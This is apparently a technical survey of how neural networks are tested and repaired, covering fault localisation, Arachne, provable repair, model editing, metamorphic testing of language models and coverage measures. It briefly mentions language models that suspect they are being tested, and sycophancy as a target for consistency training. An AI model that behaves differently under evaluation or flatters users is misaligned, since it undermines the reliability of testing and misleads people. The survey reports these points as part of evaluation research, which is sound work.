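The toy network with h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂) and y = h₁ − h₂ classifies (0.6, 0.4) as "car". Suppose the correct label is "face". Lowering the weight 2 to 1.6 changes y from 0.2 to −0.04, which is "face", and raising the weight 3 to 3.6 has the same effect. Neither weight was wrong in the way that a line of code can be wrong. Both changes also turn (1, 0.7) from "car" into "face", which is a second repair or a new failure depending on the correct label of that input.

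For ordinary programs, *fault localisation* tools rank lines of code by how closely their use matches the pattern of failed tests. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, applied the same formulas to neurons. One of them, Tarantula, is

suspiciousness = F / (F + P)

where F is the share of failed tests that activate the neuron and P is the share of passed tests that do. A neuron that is active in 8 of 10 failed tests and 18 of 90 passed tests scores 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. One that is active in every test scores 0.5.

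A neuron can get a high score without being defective. If dark photographs often fail, a neuron that correctly detects darkness will look suspicious. Eniser and colleagues selected a group of neurons because they thought that finding a single defective one has limited value when a network's answer combines the effects of many. To check their choice, they altered correctly classified images to activate the suspicious neurons more strongly, and the network misclassified many of the altered images. This shows that the neurons can affect the answer, but not that changing their weights would correct the original failures.

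Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, ranked whole paths of neurons instead and reported a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. They also used generated images, so the same doubt applies. They warn that a misclassification doesn't necessarily mean there is a bug, since nobody expects a network to classify everything correctly.

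### Retraining on the failures

Developers can add the failures to the training data and train the network again, which avoids having to identify the weights responsible. Pei and colleagues did this with three small digit-recognition networks, LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. They added 100 images generated by DeepXplore to the 60,000 training images, labelled them by the networks' majority vote, and trained for five more epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with the same number of random images or adversarial examples.

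The comparison is fair in that every network received the same amount of extra data. But in the main DeepXplore experiments, these three designs misread only 1.0% to 1.7% of the MNIST test images, too few for a gain of three points, so the networks here were probably less accurate to begin with. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the retrained networks now handle the kinds of image that DeepXplore found.

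In *DeepRepair*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2020) pointed out that developers can usually collect only a few failures from real use, and that a network retrained on them may learn to handle only those few. Their tool uses *style transfer*, which redraws one picture with the texture of another, to copy the noise or blur of the failed images onto ordinary training images. A few failures can then produce thousands of training images whose labels are already known. They tested 15 kinds of image damage and reported better accuracy on damaged images without any loss on clean ones.

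Sensei, a tool that Yu and colleagues describe, builds fuzzing into the training itself:

1. For each training image, try a small set of altered versions.
2. Train on the version that the network handles worst.
3. In the next epoch, start the search from that version.
4. To save time, skip images whose altered versions the network already handles well.

The search adapts as the network changes, whereas a fixed collection of failures goes out of date once the network has learned from it. The tester still has to limit the alterations so that they don't change the correct label.

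### Arachne: searching for new weights

Retraining can change every weight, including those that produce correct answers. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) presents Arachne, a tool that repairs a network by changing only a few weights. It selects them only from those leading into the output layer, because changes to earlier layers are likely to have wider effects.

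Arachne first chooses which weights to change:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the failing inputs with respect to each weight.
2. Keep the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each failing input.
3. Calculate each remaining weight's influence on the output, which is the weight multiplied by the activation it receives.
4. Discard any weight that another weight beats on both gradient and influence.

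Here is the last step for four weights:

| Weight | Gradient | Influence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | Kept |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | Kept |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | Discarded, because B is higher on both |
| D | 0.1 | 0.8 | Kept |

Arachne then looks for new values with *particle swarm optimisation*. Each of 100 "particles" is a full set of candidate values for the chosen weights. In every round, each particle moves towards the best values it has found so far and the best that any particle has found, with some randomness. The search runs for at most 100 rounds and scores each candidate by

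fitness = (number repaired + 1) / (loss on failing inputs + 1) + (number still correct + 1) / (loss on working inputs + 1)

The working inputs, 200 training images that the network classified correctly, dominate the fitness score. Suppose one failing image has a loss of 3 and the working images have a loss of 0.2. Repairing the failing image and lowering its loss to 0.5 adds 1.08 to the fitness. If the same change raises the loss on the working images to 0.21, that subtracts 1.38, even if the network still classifies all of them correctly, so Arachne would reject the repair.

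Sohn and colleagues stopped training three image classifiers early so that they would have plenty of failures, then used Arachne to try to correct one misclassified image at a time. Arachne succeeded in 20% of attempts on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 37% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on German traffic signs. A baseline that changed randomly chosen weights never succeeded, but it could change only one weight per image, while Arachne could change several.

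The researchers also gave Arachne five failures of the same type, such as birds that the CIFAR-10 classifier had labelled as deer. Arachne repaired 44% of these, while retraining on the same images repaired 75%. But they counted an attempt as a success only if it repaired at least one failure and broke none of the 200 working images. By that standard, Arachne succeeded in 80% of attempts and retraining in 20%, although retraining broke only about two of the 200 working images (1%).

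The unseen test images give a fuller picture. These are the average numbers of images, out of 10,000, whose classification changed after a repair aimed at each classifier's most common error:

| Repair | Newly correct | Newly wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, Arachne | 67 | 89 | −22 |
| Fashion MNIST, retraining | 141 | 122 | +19 |
| CIFAR-10, Arachne | 106 | 98 | +8 |
| CIFAR-10, retraining | 549 | 452 | +97 |

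Arachne's repairs caused almost no new errors on the 200 images that guided its search, but they caused errors on about 1.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images that had previously been classified correctly. A developer who checked only those 200 images would have missed these errors. Retraining changed far more answers but left both classifiers slightly more accurate.

On CIFAR-10, Arachne was used to stop a network from labelling cats as dogs. It corrected about 90 cats in the test set but made the network misclassify about 51 dogs it had previously got right, so it mostly moved the boundary between the two classes. Sohn and colleagues likewise think Arachne shifts a network's priorities without teaching it anything new. That can be worth doing if one kind of mistake is much more dangerous than the other. They recommend it as a stopgap until developers can retrain the network.

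The accuracy losses from repeated stopgap repairs add up. When Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne 20 failures of a fully trained CIFAR-10 classifier, one after another, it repaired 15. Accuracy on 5,000 held-out images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a net loss of about 115 correct answers.

Later tools try to reduce this damage. NeuRecover uses the network's training history to find weights that have changed a lot and now worsen results on inputs that an earlier version classified correctly. Its developers write in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) that existing studies had reduced the number of newly broken inputs but had not reported repairs that broke none.

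### Provable repair

Arachne and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of new examples) may each fail to find a repair that exists. Sotoudeh and Thakur wanted a method that either finds a repair of a given kind or proves that none exists.

Changing a weight in a ReLU network changes how strongly a neuron responds, but it may also switch neurons on or off, which makes the output hard to predict. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these two effects by keeping two copies of the weights. The first copy never changes and determines which neurons are on. The repair changes one layer of the second copy, which is used to calculate the output. Because the neurons' on and off states are fixed, the output changes in proportion to the change in the weights. Each requirement then becomes a linear inequality, and finding the smallest change that satisfies all of them is a *linear program*, which existing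 solvers handle well.

A network with one neuron is enough to show this. Its output is ReLU(2x − 1), which is 1 for the input 1 and 3 for the input 2. Suppose the output for 1 should be at least 1.6, and the output for 2 should be no more than 4.4. If the repair adds Δ to the weight 2, the requirements become

1 + Δ ≥ 1.6, so Δ ≥ 0.6

3 + 2Δ ≤ 4.4, so Δ ≤ 0.7

The smallest solution is Δ = 0.6, which gives outputs of 1.6 and 4.2. If the output for 2 had to stay at or below 4, Δ could be at most 0.5, and the solver would report that no change to this weight works.

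The input 0.4 shows what the second copy is for. In the original network the neuron's sum is −0.2, so the neuron is off. Changing the weight to 2.6 in an ordinary network would raise the sum to 0.04 and switch the neuron on. In the repaired network the original weights still determine whether the neuron is on, so it stays off and the output stays at 0. The drawback is that the repaired output jumps from 0 to 0.3 at x = 0.5, where the original neuron switches on, so two almost identical inputs can get noticeably different outputs.

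The guarantee covers only the inputs in the specification. It does not extend to other dark photographs, or to inputs outside the specification that the network used to get right. The method makes the smallest possible change to the weights, but this is not necessarily the smallest change to the network's behaviour. If a label in the specification is wrong, the repaired network will give that wrong answer.

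In their first experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, a photograph classifier that they restricted to nine classes, using 752 unaltered photographs that such networks often misclassify. The repair raised its accuracy on those photographs from 18.6% to 100%. Its accuracy on about 500 ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13.4 and 15.4 points for two runs of plain fine-tuning. The 5.3-point figure is optimistic because it comes from the layer whose repair reduced accuracy least on those same 500 photographs. The experiment could not measure generalisation because the 752 photographs had no common feature.

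A second experiment did measure it. A digit classifier got 96.5% of clear MNIST digits right but only 19.5% of foggy ones. This time each requirement covered infinitely many images: every mixture of a clear digit and its foggy version, from no fog to full fog. Between the points where neurons switch on or off, the output follows a straight line, so the method has to check only the ends of each stretch. For 100 digits, this came to 16,024 points. The table compares a repair of the network's second layer with fine-tuning on the same number of points, at two learning rates:

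| Digits used | Method | Gain on foggy test digits (points) | Loss on clear test digits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provable repair | 30.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | 27.5 | 8.3 |
| 10 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 | 4.2 | 56.0 |
| 100 | Provable repair | 42.9 | 2.4 |
| 100 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | 60.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 | 37.7 | 31.4 |

With 10 digits, provable repair corrected more new foggy digits than fine-tuning and lost less accuracy. With 100, fine-tuning at the lower learning rate corrected many more new foggy digits, with an extra accuracy loss of less than one point, and took 1.6 seconds instead of 11 minutes. The higher rate was disastrous, so a developer needs held-out data to choose the settings. A developer who has that data and a fair number of failures may do better with ordinary fine-tuning, unless they need the guarantee.

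The third experiment used a small network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions and sometimes broke a safety rule about which advice it may give. The repair made the network obey the rule everywhere on ten two-dimensional slices of its input space. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations found elsewhere and caused no errors on 5,466 inputs that the network had previously handled correctly. Fine-tuning corrected slightly more violations, 5,250, but caused errors on 650 of those previously correct inputs.

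### Repairing the training program

Adjusting a few weights after training can reduce the failures caused by a badly chosen learning rate or loss function, but it doesn't correct the choice itself. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing DNN Architecture*, tested tools that change the program's settings and retrain the network. They used nine real faults from Stack Overflow and 21 that the mutation tool DeepCrime inserted.

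One tool, AutoTrainer, watches for symptoms such as vanishing gradients and applies a fixed list of remedies. Two others, HEBO and BOHB, come from machine learning and use the results of earlier attempts to predict which settings to try next. The baseline picked settings at random. The researchers measured each repair by

improvement rate = (repaired score − faulty score) / (score of the known fix − faulty score)

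If the faulty network scores 50%, the known fix 80% and the repair 65%, the rate is 0.5. The table gives the number of cases with a statistically significant improvement, and the median rate when each tool had 20 times the original training time:

| Tool | Cases improved, out of 52 | Median improvement rate |
|---|---|---|
| HEBO | 36 | 0.55 |
| BOHB | 35 | 0.45 |
| Random choice | 33 | 0.55 |
| AutoTrainer | 27 | 0.18 |

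Random choice did about as well as the best dedicated tool. HEBO did slightly better only when given 50 times the original training time. The repairs by random choice, HEBO and BOHB were also hard to learn from, because they typically changed 80% to 90% of the settings when the known fix changed only a few. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 27 settings, these three methods repaired none of the three faults within the 20-fold limit, and AutoTrainer repaired one.

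Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, added language models to the comparison. They gave GPT-4 each faulty program and asked what was wrong with it. On average it named 84% of the known faults, compared with 31% for the best of four specialised tools. It listed six or seven possible faults per program, which makes it easier to include the right one, but 39% of its suggestions were correct, compared with 23% for the next best.

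GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 each improved 28 of the 30 faulty programs. HEBO and BOHB improved 19, random choice improved 17, and AutoTrainer improved 10. GPT-4's median improvement rate was 1.0, which is as good as the known fixes.

The individual scores suggest that the models did not always repair the inserted fault. Seven of the programs sorted news stories, each with a different fault and an accuracy between 28% and 67%. After GPT-4's repairs, all seven scored 81%. Eight faulty programs for estimating where an eye is looking also had identical errors after repair. GPT-4 had probably recognised a familiar task and supplied settings that work well for it. Its repairs shared only 18% of their types of change with the known fixes for the inserted faults. This hardly matters to a developer with a textbook task, since the program now works. But the results are weaker evidence that a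 language model could diagnose an unusual network for which nobody has published good settings.

One of the two programs that no GPT model improved had a fault in how it prepared its data. Its accuracy stayed at 10%, but reached 99% with the known fix. Kim and colleagues excluded faults in the training data from their 2023 comparison because none of the repair tools could handle them. The shortage of dark photographs is one such fault.

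### Editing facts in language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem when a model gives an outdated or false answer, such as naming a company's former head as its current one. *Model editing* changes some of the weights so that the model gives a corrected answer. As with Arachne, the edit should fix the answer to the original question and to other wordings of it, without changing unrelated answers.

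The resemblance has limits. An outdated fact may have been correct when the developers trained the model, so it isn't necessarily the result of a mistake. An edit should also change some other answers. If a company has a new head, for example, the model should also change its answer about where the head of the company was born. An image classifier has no obvious counterpart to this kind of inference. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes experiments in which editing methods that seemed to teach a model only one fixed answer did better when the model was used more freely, because it could combine the new fact with what it already knew. The benefit was larger for more capable models.

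Side effects are a serious problem here too, especially when edits accumulate. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that after 100 edits in a row, two existing methods had reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model, to nearly zero on judging sentiment, grammar and paraphrases. Guessing would score about 50% on these two-choice tasks, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers at all. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) found substantial damage to arithmetic, sentiment analysis and logical inference when two popular methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, made thousands of edits at once. Both papers introduce a new method that avoided nearly all the damage, in one case after 500 edits and in the other after 10,000. The inventors ran these comparisons themselves, so the failures of the older methods and the success of the new ones both need independent confirmation.

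Plain fine-tuning had a poor reputation for this task. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) blamed the practice of training on one edit until the model had learned it, then moving on to the next. They instead made repeated passes through all the edits in small batches, as in ordinary training, and chose more carefully which weights to train. Their version made 100,000 edits without harming the model's general abilities, ten times as many as earlier work had managed. But it needs the edits to be available together, so it doesn't suit a developer who has to correct each failure as users report it.

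## Metamorphic testing of language models

Metamorphic testing helps developers find a language model's wrong answers by comparing its answers to two related texts, without knowing the right answer to either. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched the literature back to 1998 and found no study from before 2018 that applied the method to language.

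### CheckList

In *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked testers to list the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation or the order of events, and to test each one in up to three ways. The table shows the three types of test, with results for Google's commercial model for judging whether a text is positive or negative:

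| Test type | Example | Expected result | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food." | Negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Change "Cuba" to "Canada" in a message to an airline | Same answer | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to the message | No more positive than before | 34.6% |

Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations, so they work on unlabelled text. A minimum functionality test needs a label, but one template can supply many labelled sentences. The example in the table comes from a template with slots for the negation, the verb and the thing. Ten choices for each slot would give 1,000 sentences labelled negative.

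These tests revealed differences that ordinary accuracy figures did not show. Two models for detecting duplicate questions, BERT and RoBERTa, were 91.1% and 91.3% accurate on a standard test set. Ribeiro and colleagues then gave them pairs of questions, one about a person's life before becoming, for example, an agent, and the other about their life afterward. BERT wrongly classified every pair as duplicates, while RoBERTa made no mistakes.

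### When the output is free text

The models tested with CheckList each did one task and produced either a score or an answer from a short list, so their outputs were easy to compare. A large language model produces free-form text and can express the same answer in different words. For example, "Unknown" and "The text doesn't say" should count as equal, but an exact text comparison would report a violation.

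Testers often use a second model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. They compare the lists by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Cho and colleagues counted two answers as equivalent above 0.8 and as different below 0.4. A pair scoring 0.6 is neither, so it would violate both a relation that requires equivalent answers and one that requires different answers.

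Answers also vary between runs. Language models usually choose words partly at random, and Zheng and colleagues note that hardware can cause variation even when the tester turns this randomness off. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and "no" otherwise. Two runs on the same question will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A tester who reworded the question between runs might wrongly blame the rewording for the disagreement.

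The input to a language model includes instructions and the text to work on. Cho and colleagues changed only the text, so the model received the same instructions both times. Since one model can do many tasks, testers also have to check that a relation suits the task. Changing "tallest" to "highest" should not affect the answer to a question about buildings, but changing "great" to "superb" in a film review may correctly raise a score for how positive the review is.

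### 560,000 tests on three models

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks and implemented 36 of them in a tool called LLMorph. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one statement follows from another, scoring sentiment, and identifying how two people or things in a text are related. They sampled 1,000 inputs for each task and ran about 560,000 tests in total.

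One of the violations came from GPT-4 and a paraphrase:

1. GPT-4 received a premise and a hypothesis and had to decide whether the hypothesis followed from the premise ("entailment"), contradicted it, or did neither ("neutral").
2. It answered "neutral".
3. LLMorph paraphrased the input and asked again with the same instructions.
4. GPT-4 answered "entailment".
5. Paraphrasing should not change the answer, so LLMorph reported a violation.

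The first answer was right because the premise gave no evidence that the man was performing. He could have been playing at home. LLMorph could report the violation without identifying the right answer.

In another example, from *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), the tool only added spaces. According to the passage, the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asked which geological features glaciers form. GPT-4o first answered "unknown" and then, with the extra spaces, "cirque". The researchers judged "unknown" to be correct, reasoning that a cirque forms glaciers and is not formed by them. Geologists would accept "cirque", since glaciers do carve them, but this isn't in the passage, and the instructions allowed only information from the passage. The right answer therefore depends on how strictly one reads the instructions.

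On average, the models violated the 36 relations in 18% of tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, 21%. The rates for individual relations varied much more:

| Change to the text | Expected answer | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 10% |
| Different capitalisation | Same | 10% |
| Extra spaces | Same | 12% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Synonyms | Same | 19% |
| Keywords removed | Different | 39% |
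| Two names swapped in a one-way relation, such as parent and child | Opposite relation | 80% |

The first row is a control. In 10% of its tests, the answers failed to match even though the text had not changed, so the cause must have been random variation or a mistake in comparing the answers. Changing the capitalisation made no difference to this rate, and paraphrasing raised it by only seven percentage points, to 17%. The effect of paraphrasing may be somewhat larger than this, because the task of naming relations, which had the most violations, made up a larger share of the tests with no change. Still, reporting all 17% as failures caused by rewording would overstate the problem considerably.

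Cho and colleagues reran every violating pair nine more times. Of these pairs, 28% violated the relation in all ten runs, 62% did so in at least six, and 8% did so only in the first. The researchers concluded that random variation was not a major concern. Most of the violations were repeatable, but a single run is not enough to tell which ones.

### What the labels add

The four datasets came with correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could compare the relations with an ordinary labelled test of the original text. These are the results for every 100 tests, with rounding:

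| | Relation held | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer right | 53 | 11 |
| Original answer wrong | 27 | 10 |

In 11% of tests, the metamorphic test flagged a problem that the label on the original text could not reveal. But the metamorphic test used two of the model's answers, while the labelled test checked only one. When the answer should stay the same, the tester could also apply the original label to the altered text, and would probably find many of these errors that way.

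On the task of naming relations in a text, 27 of the 37 wrong answers satisfied the metamorphic relation. A model that misunderstands a passage will often misunderstand a paraphrase of it in the same way. The true number is probably lower because the labels for this task were unreliable. Several relations could be right for one text, and the researchers picked one at random as the label. Consistently wrong answers were also common on the other three tasks, where the original answer was wrong but satisfied the metamorphic relation in between 13 and 23 of every 100 tests.

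### False alarms

The researchers then checked 967 violations by hand, sampling three for nearly every combination of model, task and relation. They judged 62% to be genuine errors and 38% to be false alarms. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. Because the sample gave rare and common violations equal weight, the share of false alarms over all 560,000 tests could be quite different.

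The most common cause was a bad alteration. One relation adds a spelling mistake, which should leave the answer unchanged, but in a question about the capital of Chile it turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a model can hardly be faulted for misunderstanding. The researchers used Hermes 2, one of the models under test, to write the more complex alterations, such as paraphrases, and acknowledged that this might have biased the results.

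Comparing answers caused other false alarms. In question answering, 31% of them arose because the similarity score failed to match two ways of saying that the answer was unknown. In naming relations, 24% arose because two different answers were both right. Charles II, for example, was both the son and successor of Charles I.

Repeating a test removes only some false alarms. When the alteration had changed the text's meaning, the violation appeared in all ten runs in 46% of cases, compared with 21% for genuine errors. A persistent violation may therefore mean only that the alteration changed the meaning.

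The comparison can also miss real errors. Cho and colleagues set their similarity thresholds to keep only 75% of the genuine violations in a preliminary sample. A stricter definition of equality would catch more errors but raise more false alarms.

### Newer models

The three models in that study are now far behind the best. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models, the strongest being GPT-4.1, so their results are also somewhat dated. But they took more care over the paraphrases. They kept a paraphrase only if one language model judged that it asked for exactly the same information and a second found that each wording implied the other. When people checked about 1,250 pairs, agreement was between 92% and 98%, depending on the dataset.

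Accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the model was right with the original wording and mostly wrong with the paraphrases, or the reverse. Accuracy can stay nearly the same because these changes offset each other. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and rewording spoils ten answers but corrects nine others, accuracy falls by only one point although 19 answers have switched between right and wrong.

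Up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting answers, but this figure is more sensitive to paraphrases that change a question's meaning. If 5% of paraphrases do so and each question has five, about 23% of the sets contain at least one.

Other recent results show little or no effect from rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines how models choose what to deal with first. Of its 285 reworded prompts, 262 passed two judges' checks, and these caused no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), eight of nine models gave consistent answers 100% of the time when questions about values were reworded, while people did so about 85% of the time. Models can therefore be more consistent than people, at least when choosing among fixed answers, but this doesn't make their answers better.

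The best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 544 easy questions in groups of four, with an original and three variants in each group. The variants change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

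On a single try, the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to answer every variant in a group correctly across repeated runs, they succeeded on 85.8% of groups on average, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would answer all four variants correctly in two runs each only 0.97⁸ = 78% of the time. The actual average is higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions, and a developer can look for what those questions have in common.

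Much of the remaining weakness is in vision. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, although only 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

The exam is not strictly a metamorphic test, because Kelly and colleagues graded every answer against a known correct one. This avoids the earlier study's problems with false alarms and consistently wrong answers, but people have to write and label the questions. They also kept only original questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts. The results therefore show that the best models still make mistakes on easy questions, but not how often they do so in everyday use.

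### Invented facts and agents

A language model may invent a fact and state it fluently, an error known as *hallucination*. Some of the relations that Cho and colleagues collected test for this with a second question based on the first answer. If a model says who wrote a book, the tester can ask whether that person wrote it, and the answer should be yes. If the model says no, it has contradicted itself. A yes is only weak evidence that the first answer was correct, because the model may be repeating its invention.

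Relations can also cover *agents*, models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as searching the web or running programs. Terragni suggests that the order in which a system calls several agents should not affect the final result, provided that their tasks don't depend on the order. If an agent books the cheapest suitable flight, adding a more expensive flight to the list should not change its choice. The tester has to reset the test environment between runs, since the first run may have booked the last seat.

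Some models now also suspect that they are being tested, which no ordinary program can do.

### Acting on a violation

As with image classifiers, developers can't trace a violation to one faulty weight, and Terragni points out that those who build on a language model may never have seen its training data. They can rewrite the instructions, filter the answers or train the model further, but the violation doesn't indicate which of these will work.

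Asking a question in several ways and taking the majority answer, an obvious remedy, did not generally help in the main experiments of Faghih and colleagues. The majority answer across all wordings was more accurate than the answer to the original question in only 8 of 52 combinations of model and dataset. Faghih and colleagues did report some improvement from a version in which the model writes the paraphrases itself.

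Developers can also train a model to satisfy the relations. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose scoring a model on

(score for each answer separately) + λ × (consistency between related answers)

where λ sets how much consistency counts. In the simplest version, the consistency score is 0 if the relation holds and −1 if it doesn't. One of their examples is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Adding "I think the answer is B" to a factual question should not change the model's answer, so a training program can penalise any change.

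A model that never changes its answer is perfectly consistent, so Pres and colleagues also require correct answers or some other outside measure of quality. They cite an experiment in which training for consistency made models built to study sycophancy more sycophantic. Requiring an outside measure brings back some of the labelling that metamorphic testing was supposed to avoid.

Terragni recommends a less demanding use, which is to rerun the same tests whenever the model or its instructions change and compare the violation rates. Many false alarms will appear in both versions, so a rise from 18% to 25% would be a good reason to investigate even if a third of the original violations were false. Rerunning the unchanged texts as well would show whether the new version is more sensitive to rewording or just less predictable.

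## Coverage measures inside language models

Metamorphic tests compare only a language model's answers. Several groups have instead applied coverage measures designed for image networks to the model's internal activations.

### What to count

Today's language models are *transformers*, which split text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which combines information across tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. A neuron therefore has one activation per token, so the tester has to decide when to count it as activated by the whole text.

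If a single token above the threshold is enough, long texts are more likely to activate a neuron. For example, if a neuron exceeds its threshold on a random 1% of tokens, a 20-token text has an 18% chance of activating it, and a 200-token text has an 87% chance. A tester could raise coverage just by joining short texts.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) instead average each neuron's activation over all the tokens. This removes most of the advantage of longer texts but can hide a brief response. If a neuron's activation is 10 on one token and 0 on the rest, the average is 0.5 for a text of 20 tokens and 0.05 for one of 200. With a threshold of 0.25, only the short text counts as activating the neuron. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) use only the last token of the prompt. In the models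 they tested, a token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt.

Measures based on pairs of neurons soon become impractical. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an openly available model, has 32 blocks. Each block has 11,008 feed-forward neurons leading into 4,096 outputs, which makes 45 million pairs per block and 1.4 billion in all. Sign-sign coverage also compares every two tests in the suite. With 1,000 tests, there are 499,500 comparisons for each pair of neurons, or about 720 trillion in total, which would take more than eight days at a billion a second. Coverage would probably be close to zero anyway, because the measure requires that only one neuron in a layer change sign, and two different texts will almost always change many.

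Simpler measures can also require a lot of storage. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the activations for 8,000 prompts, so they ruled out multisection and boundary coverage, which require each neuron's activation range over all the training data.

All these measures require access to the model's internals, so outside testers can compute them for open models but not for models that a company offers only through a website or a paid interface.

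### Whether errors add coverage

Ren and colleagues tested seven measures: neuron, multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage, two versions of NLC, and causality-aware coverage. Causality-aware coverage counts the connections between neurons for which the test data show that one neuron's activation depends on the other's. They mention five models and four tasks in their introduction but list six of each when describing the experiments. Four of the six tasks are text classification, such as sorting news stories or judging sentiment, and the other two are translation and summarisation. The detailed results cover BERT, T5 and Llama 2, which are all far behind today's best models.

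To test whether errors add coverage, they started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One had small changes that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How". The other was an adversarial example, with changes such as "medicwne" for "medicine" that made the answer wrong. They then added each set of copies to the originals and measured the increase in coverage. The copies that left the answer the same serve as a control, which the DeepGauge experiment lacked.

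These are the average increases for models that, like Llama 2, generate text one token at a time:

| Measure | Noisy copies added (points) | Adversarial copies added (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Multisection, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Across all models and measures, Ren and colleagues put the average advantage of the adversarial copies over the noisy ones at 0.32%. They also give it as 0.28%, and their printed results work out at about 0.23 percentage points. Whichever figure is right, the noisy copies produced about 95% as much new coverage as the adversarial ones. The difference was statistically significant for most measures other than NLC, so errors do seem to add some coverage, but too little for a tester to tell from it whether a suite contains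 errors.

Adding ordinary texts should also produce about as large a rise in strong activation coverage as adding the adversarial copies did. The 5,000 original texts alone pushed between 45% and 50% of neurons above their recorded maximums. If those maximums came from a sample of about 5,000 texts, the calculation used for the MNIST networks gives 50% for the originals and about two-thirds after another 5,000 ordinary texts. With the adversarial copies, coverage rose to between 62% and 70%.

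### Variety and balance

Coverage was a better indicator of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two narrower suites, one the same size and one larger, both made by repeatedly altering a small share of the originals. They expected the originals to have the highest coverage, followed by the larger narrow suite and then the smaller one. The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 combinations of model and measure, where chance would produce five or six. Including translation and summarisation, the total was 44 of 55.

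The two versions of NLC accounted for three of the seven failures. Neuron coverage accounted for another three, all at low thresholds, where it was close to its maximum for every suite. On BERT with a threshold of 0.25, all three suites scored 100%. Strong activation coverage separated the suites clearly, with scores of 45%, 36% and 26% on Llama 2.

To test balance across categories, the researchers compared coverage for 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts split equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 combinations.

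These contrasts are very large, and a tester hardly needs a coverage measure to notice that a suite is mostly near-copies or is missing a whole class. For image networks, Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared random suites of natural images, which differ much less from one another, and found that coverage and diversity were largely unrelated. Coverage may therefore be able to detect a badly repetitive suite but not rank two reasonable ones.

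### Generating texts with coverage as a guide

Ren and colleagues also built a coverage-guided fuzzer that changes texts by replacing words with synonyms, altering tenses or repeating words. *LeCov* (2024) describes a similar one with measures designed for language models. From 1,000 starting texts, Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 new ones with each method:

| Guidance | Adversarial examples per 10,000 |
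|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

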